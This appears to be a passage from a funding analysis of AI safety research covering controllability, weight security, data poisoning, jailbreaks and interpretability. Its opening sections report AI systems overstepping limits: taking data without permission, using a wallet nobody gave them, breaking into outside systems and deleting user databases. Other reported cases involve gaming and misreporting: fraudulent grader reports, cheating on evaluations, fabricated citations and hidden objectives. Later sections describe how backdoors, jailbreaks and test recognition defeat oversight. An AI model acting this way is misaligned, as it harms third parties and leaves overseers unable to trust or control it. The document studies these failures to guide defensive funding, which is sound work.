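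### OpenAI's published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. The earliest dates from January and most are from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An AI grader marked some of the responses as correct.

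In another case, on 26 June, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first cases OpenAI released under its new reporting framework. During one training run, a model left notes telling itself to disregard its usual constraints, and did so 27 times. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. Other models invented data or a citation when they could not find what a task required.

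These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it examined and chooses which cases to publish. It adopted the framework only after outsiders had exposed a case it had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that, in this case, OpenAI's agents used a wiki site to share tips for cheating on evaluations. A company that looks harder for failures and publishes more of them will also appear to have worse models than one that does neither.

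Of the four cases published in mid-October, all from June, OpenAI did not notice three until August or September. These delays are more informative than the number of cases, because a human who finds out two months later cannot press an off switch in time, however good their judgement. OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such work. Most of the expense is engineering and running costs, which the company can pay without outside grants.

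There is some disagreement over what the cases reveal about the models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that today's models are secretly working towards long-term goals and thinks they are more likely chasing high scores. But he adds that a model with a hidden long-term goal could behave in exactly the same way. If so, collecting more incidents will not settle the question, which is one reason to fund research on reading a model's internals.

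### The case for more money

Some failures have already affected customers. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints from several developers that the model deleted files and whole databases without permission. An AI wrote this entry from news coverage, so its details deserve some caution. The independent evaluator METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

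OpenAI's own cases are weaker evidence of failure in deployed products, because most happened in training or testing. But several of those tests affected other people's websites and accounts. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledges that misalignment began to cause new types of real-world impact in 2026.

The second argument is that oversight has to improve as models do. In the off-switch example, a human who errs 5% of the time is good enough to supervise a machine that is 95% confident but not one that is 99% confident. More capable models will also do work that is harder to check, so humans will make more errors at a time when fewer are tolerable. A research budget that was adequate last year may therefore be too small this year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

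Few people do this work compared with the number building the models. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. Some good projects also appear to lack funding. In its first round, the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund 41 proposals, which would have cost about £18 million at roughly £450,000 each. The unmet need within the shortlist is at most this amount, since some of the proposals presumably fell short on quality.

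The case for outside funding is much stronger for some parts of the field than for others. Companies already pay to adjust models' behaviour after initial training, because customers want models that do as they ask. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 staff do this work "in some sense", compared with 10 to 50 people working on removing dangerous knowledge from models. A donor who funded more of this adjustment work would mostly be covering costs that companies would otherwise pay. Theory, independent replication and tests of oversight methods have less commercial value, so outside money probably does more good there.

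### Is full control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no one can fully control an AI system more intelligent than people. A system that follows orders literally can cause disaster if an order is badly worded, while one that instead does what it judges best for people is itself in charge. Arrangements in between trade some safety for control, or the reverse. He also argues that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system that outthinks them, and that a single failure of a powerful enough system may be disastrous.

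Yampolskiy also argues that perfect obedience is impossible. If someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey, it fails to follow the order whether it complies or refuses.

The puzzle proves less than it seems to, because no person could satisfy that order either. Operators need a machine that stops when they tell it to, not one that can obey every possible sentence. Similarly, engineers can build a particular program that they can verify, even though no general method can verify every possible program. This second argument is of limited use today because no one can verify a large neural network in that way.

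Yampolskiy's argument about a single failure is harder to dismiss. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63%. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%. But any constant annual risk eventually leads to a catastrophe, so he is right that research that only lowers the risk does not provide permanent safety.

But a funder is deciding how to spend the next million pounds, and going from 63% to 10% would be an enormous benefit. Yampolskiy accepts that effort can make AI safer even if it never becomes completely safe. His argument would count against controllability research only if partial control were useless, or if it gave companies the confidence to build systems they would otherwise not have built. The second possibility is serious, but it concerns what companies do with the results.

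### Will today's methods work on stronger models?

A more practical objection is that researchers may be solving the problems of models that will soon be obsolete. UK AISI warns that methods which work now may not keep working, and Kutasov and colleagues say the same of their own methods. Arb Research lists some of the assumptions behind the usual approach of correcting a model's behaviour after its initial training, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice. If one of these assumptions fails for a stronger model, good results from weaker models could be misleading.

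The record so far is mixed. Safety training based on chats worked for chatbots but failed when the same models began to act through tools, which is the kind of failure the objection predicts. However, Anthropic has applied its newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements each time. These results cover only a few generations of models from one company, and none of the models was far more capable than the people supervising it.

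A short-lived method can still be worth funding. Suppose a method costs £1 million and brings 10 units of benefit a year. If it lasts five years, it brings 50 units. If the next model makes it useless after a year, it brings 10, which is still above the threshold of 8 units per £1 million used as an example earlier. A theoretical result that brought 3 units a year for twenty years would bring 60. The shorter the life of methods fitted to particular models, the more a funder should favour work that does not depend on any one model.

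Funders can also pay for research on whether methods keep working as models grow. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on this for their techniques, and collecting it would mean repeating the same experiments on increasingly large models. Outside researchers could do this with models whose weights are public, but only AI companies can do it with the strongest models.

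## Research on securing AI systems

Controllability research assumes that a model stays with the company that trained it. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to drop its good behaviour, which would undo much of the work described in the previous section.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against hostile states, lists several assets besides the model weights. An attacker could use a company's research and software to build a similar model, tamper with its training data to plant hidden behaviour, or collect its model's outputs to train an imitation. The company also has to protect the machines that hold these assets. It needs to keep its assets secret, unaltered and available, and these aims can require separate spending because, for example, encrypting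 a file keeps it secret but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it.

The attackers range from amateurs to criminal gangs, dishonest employees and intelligence agencies. Since 2026 they have also included the models themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses a test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

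Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider and expect most defences against state attackers to work against it too, although their draft has no measures specifically for this threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the company's ways of blocking harm from misaligned models. Spending on security can therefore also improve controllability to some extent.

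### RAND's five levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights, partly to give companies and policymakers a shared language. The report identifies 38 routes of attack and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

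Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate how long companies would need to reach the upper levels:

| Level | Strongest attacker that the company could probably stop | Time needed, as estimated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 2 to 3 years |
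| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | At least 5 years, with government help |

The jump to SL5 is very large. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of anything publicly known. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. This goal is sooner than Gekker and colleagues think possible.

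Companies don't publish their levels, so outsiders have to guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, places frontier companies broadly at SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk released by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Anthropic does not claim to be safe from sophisticated insiders, which suggests that it is slightly below SL3. The leading companies in 2026 are probably at SL3 or a little below, so none could be confident of stopping a determined state.

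Their promises are not much more ambitious. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies on weight security and other elements. But according to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and Anthropic did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4.

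The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try to go unnoticed and a company that noticed a theft might not disclose it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes one lesser breach, in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This is much less serious than copying the model's weights, because the company can cut off a user but cannot take back a copy.

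### Protecting the weights

The SL5 draft describes roughly what it would take to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. A company would keep its most capable models on a network with no outside connection. Small enclaves within that network would hold the weights and run only code that the company had tested and signed. The hardware would also limit how much data could leave an enclave, so that even an intruder who had got past every other defence could not take the weights quickly.

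Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and its outgoing connection is limited to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights over that connection would take about 230 days, but it could carry about 17,000 words of the model's output every second. Researchers who read or analyse that text would hardly notice the limit.

The draft would make other work much harder. A company that wanted to train a model across several data centres would have to move huge amounts of data between them, much of it on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training impractical. Customers could not use a model kept on a disconnected network. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access. Until a company reaches that point, meeting SL5 would reduce its sales as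 well as raise its expenses.

Chips are another weak point, because a model's weights can stay encrypted in storage, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using it. But on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks on the chip. Manufacturers need years to change a design, so a company that wants better protection in 2029 has to ask for it now.

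The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring for people with access to more sensitive systems. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign agent without government help.

### Screening training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A poisoned model might work normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then write insecure code. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the testers don't know the phrase.

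Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it. They admit that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that this part of the standard depends on research breakthroughs. Human reviewers can't make up for this weakness because they can check only a tiny sample of the data. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 33,000 working years to read a trillion words.

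Outside researchers can do much of this work without a frontier company's secrets. They can poison a small public model and test whether a detector finds the poisoning. A good detector would also help every developer, so no single company has a strong reason to pay the full cost of inventing one.

### Resisting hostile inputs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. OpenAI reports that in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

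That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and a company can suspend a user who keeps trying. OpenAI also makes its models more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. Because repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success, companies need monitoring as well as better refusals.

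Some of this work is becoming automated. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of them combined at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against several months of bounties for its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, so an independent comparison would be useful. If the result holds up, money for this kind of testing will increasingly go to compute instead of bounties.

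### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design went through a security review and that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

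Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

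The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within five hours. The test therefore provides strong evidence about how well the models find a way through a network's defences, but little about whether they would get past people looking for them.

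Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests with real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that organisations should reassess their resilience now.

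The most worrying implication for AI companies is that their RAND level can fall without any change in their defences, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. A company at SL3 can probably stop a criminal gang with ordinary skills, but it may no longer be at SL3 if the gang can hire expert help for $168 an attempt. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

The gang would first need a model without safeguards, and stealing the weights is one way to get one. Protecting the weights of a model that is good at hacking therefore also protects everyone it could be used to attack.

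### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news report based on The Washington Post's coverage.

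Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said Cathedral had seen limited information and had not reached the model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, also reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bounty programme's rules, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards.

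Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, since a security start-up gains from a dramatic breach and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. But they agree that outsiders got in through a supplier's software and read private information about Anthropic. The weights stayed safe, as one would hope with a company that separates its most sensitive systems from its ordinary ones. Still, a spy could use salaries and private messages to choose which employee to bribe or impersonate, so the security of the weights also depends on the security of the business systems.

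Anthropic could not have prevented this just by improving its own code. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI can help defenders by finding flaws in shared software before attackers do. But someone then has to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic (November 2026).

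The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so if the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. That share should rise as maintainers work through the list, but only if they can keep up with new reports.

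Clearing this list might cost less than $7 million, a fifth of what Coefficient Giving granted to Redwood Research. This assumes that each of the 4,866 reports takes two days to check and fix, or about 44 working years in total, at $150,000 a year. The time and salary figures are guesses, and some flaws would take much longer. The larger difficulty is that only a few people know each piece of software well enough to change it safely, and many of them are volunteers, so a funder might have to pay existing maintainers for years instead of hiring 44 programmers for one year.

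Large software companies are better placed to fix security flaws than volunteers who maintain free programs. Microsoft has staff for this work and customers who pay for the result, and it fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Volunteers often lack both, even when large companies depend on their program.

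### Why companies stop short of the best security

A frontier company would lose a great deal if a rival stole a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, so it will buy some security without a grant. But other people would bear much of the harm from a theft, and the company has less reason to spend money preventing that harm. Gekker and colleagues argue that markets do not deliver SL5 because each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

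In an invented example, a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The company can buy three measures, each building on the one before:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Benefit to the company | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | Falls from 10% to 4% | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Second | $100 million | Falls from 4% to 2% | $40 million | $400 million |
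| Third | $300 million | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $30 million | $300 million |

All three measures are worth buying if everyone's losses count, but the company will pay only for the first. A government subsidy for that measure would just save the company $20 million. The government would do much better to put $60 million towards the second measure, covering the gap between its cost and its benefit to the company, because the public would then gain $400 million. The third measure would need a subsidy of $270 million and is only just worth it.

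Competition makes the problem worse. *Securing AI from exfiltration* observes that security teams try not to slow down their company's research, and SL5 would slow it down considerably. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then get ahead. If that is right, a grant to one company is not enough. Governments could require the same minimum security from all AI companies, so that none falls behind by complying.

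Gekker and colleagues point out that governments also have things companies cannot buy, such as secure sites, counterintelligence and classified information about threats. They propose that companies use the US Department of Energy's laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets, and that government hackers test companies' defences. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit if governments took their advice. They disclose this, and the argument about public benefits doesn't depend on their word, but their recommendations for more auditing deserve extra scrutiny.

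Fixing shared software is similarly underfunded. Every user gains from a fix, so each can wait for someone else to pay. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a long-term programme, listed on its *Security* page, to secure "the systems everyone depends on". This may help, but a company whose models find thousands of flaws also has a particular responsibility not to leave the repairs to volunteers.

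### Arguments for spending more

The best reason to spend more now is that strong security takes a long time to build. A company can hire more safety researchers in months, but it cannot quickly replace its chips or build a new data centre. Yet some companies plan to wait. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that will harden its weight security "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at dangerous tasks. If SL4 takes two to three years to reach, the company would have a dangerous model for that long before it could protect the weights from a state.

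Preparing early for SL5 can be worthwhile even if it probably won't be needed urgently. For example, if there is a one-in-four chance that a company will urgently need SL5 in 2029, and having it on time would then prevent $2 billion of expected harm, preparatory work costing $200 million has an expected benefit of $500 million. If the chance were only one in ten, the work would just break even. Thiergart and colleagues similarly aim to preserve the option of SL5. People from OpenAI's and Anthropic's security teams contributed to their work, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

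Attackers gain better tools with each generation of models, so a company has to keep spending to maintain the same level of security.

### Costs and objections

More money does not guarantee much progress. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports specialists' ratings of how important various research areas were and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant advances in each. On a five-point scale, protecting weights and their encryption keys scored 4.5 for importance but 3.25 for progress, while access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for progress. Only four people rated each of these areas, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern makes sense because such work requires large engineering projects inside companies, and $10 million would pay for only a small part of one. A philanthropist with that amount would probably do better to fund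 data screening or software maintenance and leave secure data centres to governments and companies.

Security also has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Anthropic's delay to its next model, which Johnson (2026) covers in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, is easier to see than the effects of secrecy. Disconnected networks and strict vetting keep out spies, but they also keep out independent researchers and make it harder for anyone to check what a company says about its models. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for secure rooms where vetted outsiders can work, although few outsiders would get in.

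Another objection is that defensive research can help attackers. A model that finds flaws for a maintainer can find the same flaws for a criminal, and a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would be valuable to steal. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw on computers that have not installed it. Keeping findings secret reduces these risks but leaves fewer people able to help with repairs. Funding the search for flaws without funding the fixes is therefore a mistake. Until maintainers can deal with the reports they already have, extra money will usually do more good if it is spent on repairs rather than on finding more flaws.

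Finally, protecting one company's weights is of limited use if others give similar models away. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have public weights. If an open model catches up with a closed one after a year, good security delays the spread of the closed model's capabilities by at most a year. A year could still be enough to fix a lot of software before attackers get those capabilities. The delay's value depends largely on whether someone pays for the repairs in the meantime.

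## Research on understanding what happens inside models

Interpretability researchers search a model's internal computations for problems that a developer can miss when looking only at what the model writes and does, such as behaviour someone planted in it or shortcuts it takes without mentioning them.

Some interpretability tools need few enough resources for a student to use, while others take an expert hours to analyze one short prompt. The more demanding tools have not always worked better, and two leading teams have changed their priorities partly for that reason.

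### Activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, often thousands long. It then passes these lists through many layers, each of which uses the model's weights to compute new lists, called activations, from the previous ones. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ for every input, so they can show what the model is computing about a particular request.

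The individual positions in these lists are called neurons, and some have a clear meaning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that early researchers found an image model had a "car detector", which checked for wheels below the car. In language models, though, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

*The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a simple example of how a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 might mean "cat" when they are active together, while 1 and 3 mean "chair" and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but 10,000 neurons make about 50 million. A researcher who studies one neuron at a time will therefore not understand most of the model's concepts.

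### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, they take four steps:

1. They collect a set of requests and label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0).
2. They run the model on each request and record its activation *x* at a chosen layer.
3. They find the list of numbers *w* and the constant *b* that make *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) match the labels as closely as possible. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.
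4. They test the probe on new requests, preferably of a different kind.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has *w* = (1, 0.5, −2) and *b* = 0.5. Then *w*·*x* is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and adding *b* gives 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the estimated chance that the request is harmful is about 73%. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates the activations.

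An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of requests, but not that the model uses this information or that the information is about harm. If most of the harmful examples were also rude, the probe may be detecting rudeness. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recalls that in 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on another dataset.

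Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by "steering" the model, which means adding a positive or negative multiple of *w* to its activations while it runs. If its behaviour changes in the expected way, and doesn't change when they add a random list of the same size, the model probably uses the information. However, a probe can only find information that someone thought to label.

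### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to discover concepts that nobody has labelled. It is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*)

Here *E* is a table of learned numbers, *a* is a learned list, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The list *f* can have millions of entries, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from the features:

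*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Each column of the table *D* is the pattern of activation that belongs to one feature, and *b* is another learned list. During training, the network adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the network to use few features. Researchers also limit the size of *D*'s columns, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*. After training, a person or another AI model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and names the feature.

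Researchers choose *λ*, and their choice affects which features they find. In this invented example, the autoencoder can describe the same activation in two ways:

| Description of the activation | Reconstruction error | Total feature strength | Loss if *λ* = 0.1 | Loss if *λ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few broad features | 4 | 30 | 7 | 10 |
| Many specific features | 1 | 50 | 6 | 11 |

The autoencoder would learn the specific features at the lower setting and the broad ones at the higher. A feature can therefore be a useful description of the model's computation without being the only correct way to divide it up.

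Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When it strengthened one of them, the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

Autoencoders also lose information. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

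### Tracing how a model produces an answer

Circuit tracing aims to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not do. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable copy built from sparse features and run one prompt through it. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and drop weak connections so that a person can read the resulting graph. Then they test the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

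When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". They then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked the answer out in two steps, because the swap should not have changed the answer if the model had memorised it.

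Researchers can study safety behaviour in the same way. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. They wrote 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly when asked plainly, but only 48.1% when the prompt began with a statement of harmful intent.

The researchers found the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model uses. Features that detect harm interacted with a single refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. When they turned the refusal feature down, accuracy rose to 93%, recovering about 58 of the 67 lost answers. The researchers describe this as early work, and it covers one small model and very short questions.

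Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that understanding the results of a trace takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours for 50 words, a 10,000-word record of an agent's work would take 400 hours, if the time grows only in proportion to length.

### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim that colleagues had planted in a model. They had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the AI graders that score answers during training. For example, the model learned that these graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The colleagues also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

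Four teams that knew nothing about the aim then had three days to find it. Depending on their access, they could use interpretability tools, search the training data or question the model. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data.

This result shows that auditors with good access can find a hidden aim, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents about the supposed flaws. Some teams used sparse autoencoders effectively, but an auditor who searched the data for the right words could have found the same documents. A fairer test would give one group only the weights and another only the data.

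A planted aim may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident, because narrow extra training often leaves clear traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. An AI agent can use those traces to work out what the training was about. An aim that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such traces.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction was mostly wrong.

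The team had published the main evidence in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They tested how well probes could detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training set. A probe that could use only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts similar to the training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

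One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use all the information in an activation, including information that an autoencoder loses. For this task, a company that paid to train a large autoencoder would have got a worse detector than one that labelled some prompts and trained a probe.

But the DeepMind team already knew it was looking for harmful intent. Anthropic's auditors could not have labelled examples of what they were looking for, because they did not know what it was. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful for finding unexpected things. It would be sensible to use them, or something similar, to find out what to worry about, and then to watch for it with probes, which take little compute.

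### When a model recognises a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. It did not misbehave in any of them, but its responses to more than 80% expressed suspicion that the scenario was a test. The researchers looked for patterns in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some by contrasting sentences as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these patterns and ran the scenarios again.

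Henry reports that the model voiced less suspicion and that misbehaviour rose to as much as 8 or 9%, though it stayed between 0 and 5% in most versions of the experiment. Steering with random patterns had neither effect. Even the highest rate was below the previous model's, which was about 11%.

Nanda and colleagues consider this a leading example of useful interpretability, because Anthropic's ordinary test had stopped working and steering partly repaired it. They describe the model as deliberately behaving well to pass, while Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but under either one, a score of zero would have made the model's behaviour look better than it is when the model does not suspect a test.

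The method also required few resources. It needed only pairs of contrasting sentences and access to the model's weights, not a complete map of the model. Outside researchers did not have that access.

### Comparisons in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the long list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train the two together, rewarding them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

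Anthropic researchers tested the new method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that has been deliberately misaligned. Agents using the method did better than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This partly answers the doubt about the 2025 exercise, where the successful teams had that data. The result is probably the best recent evidence that reading a model's internals helps investigators, although the researchers were testing their own method on planted problems.

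Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model classified its situation as a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Monitors that read only that reasoning would have missed these cases.

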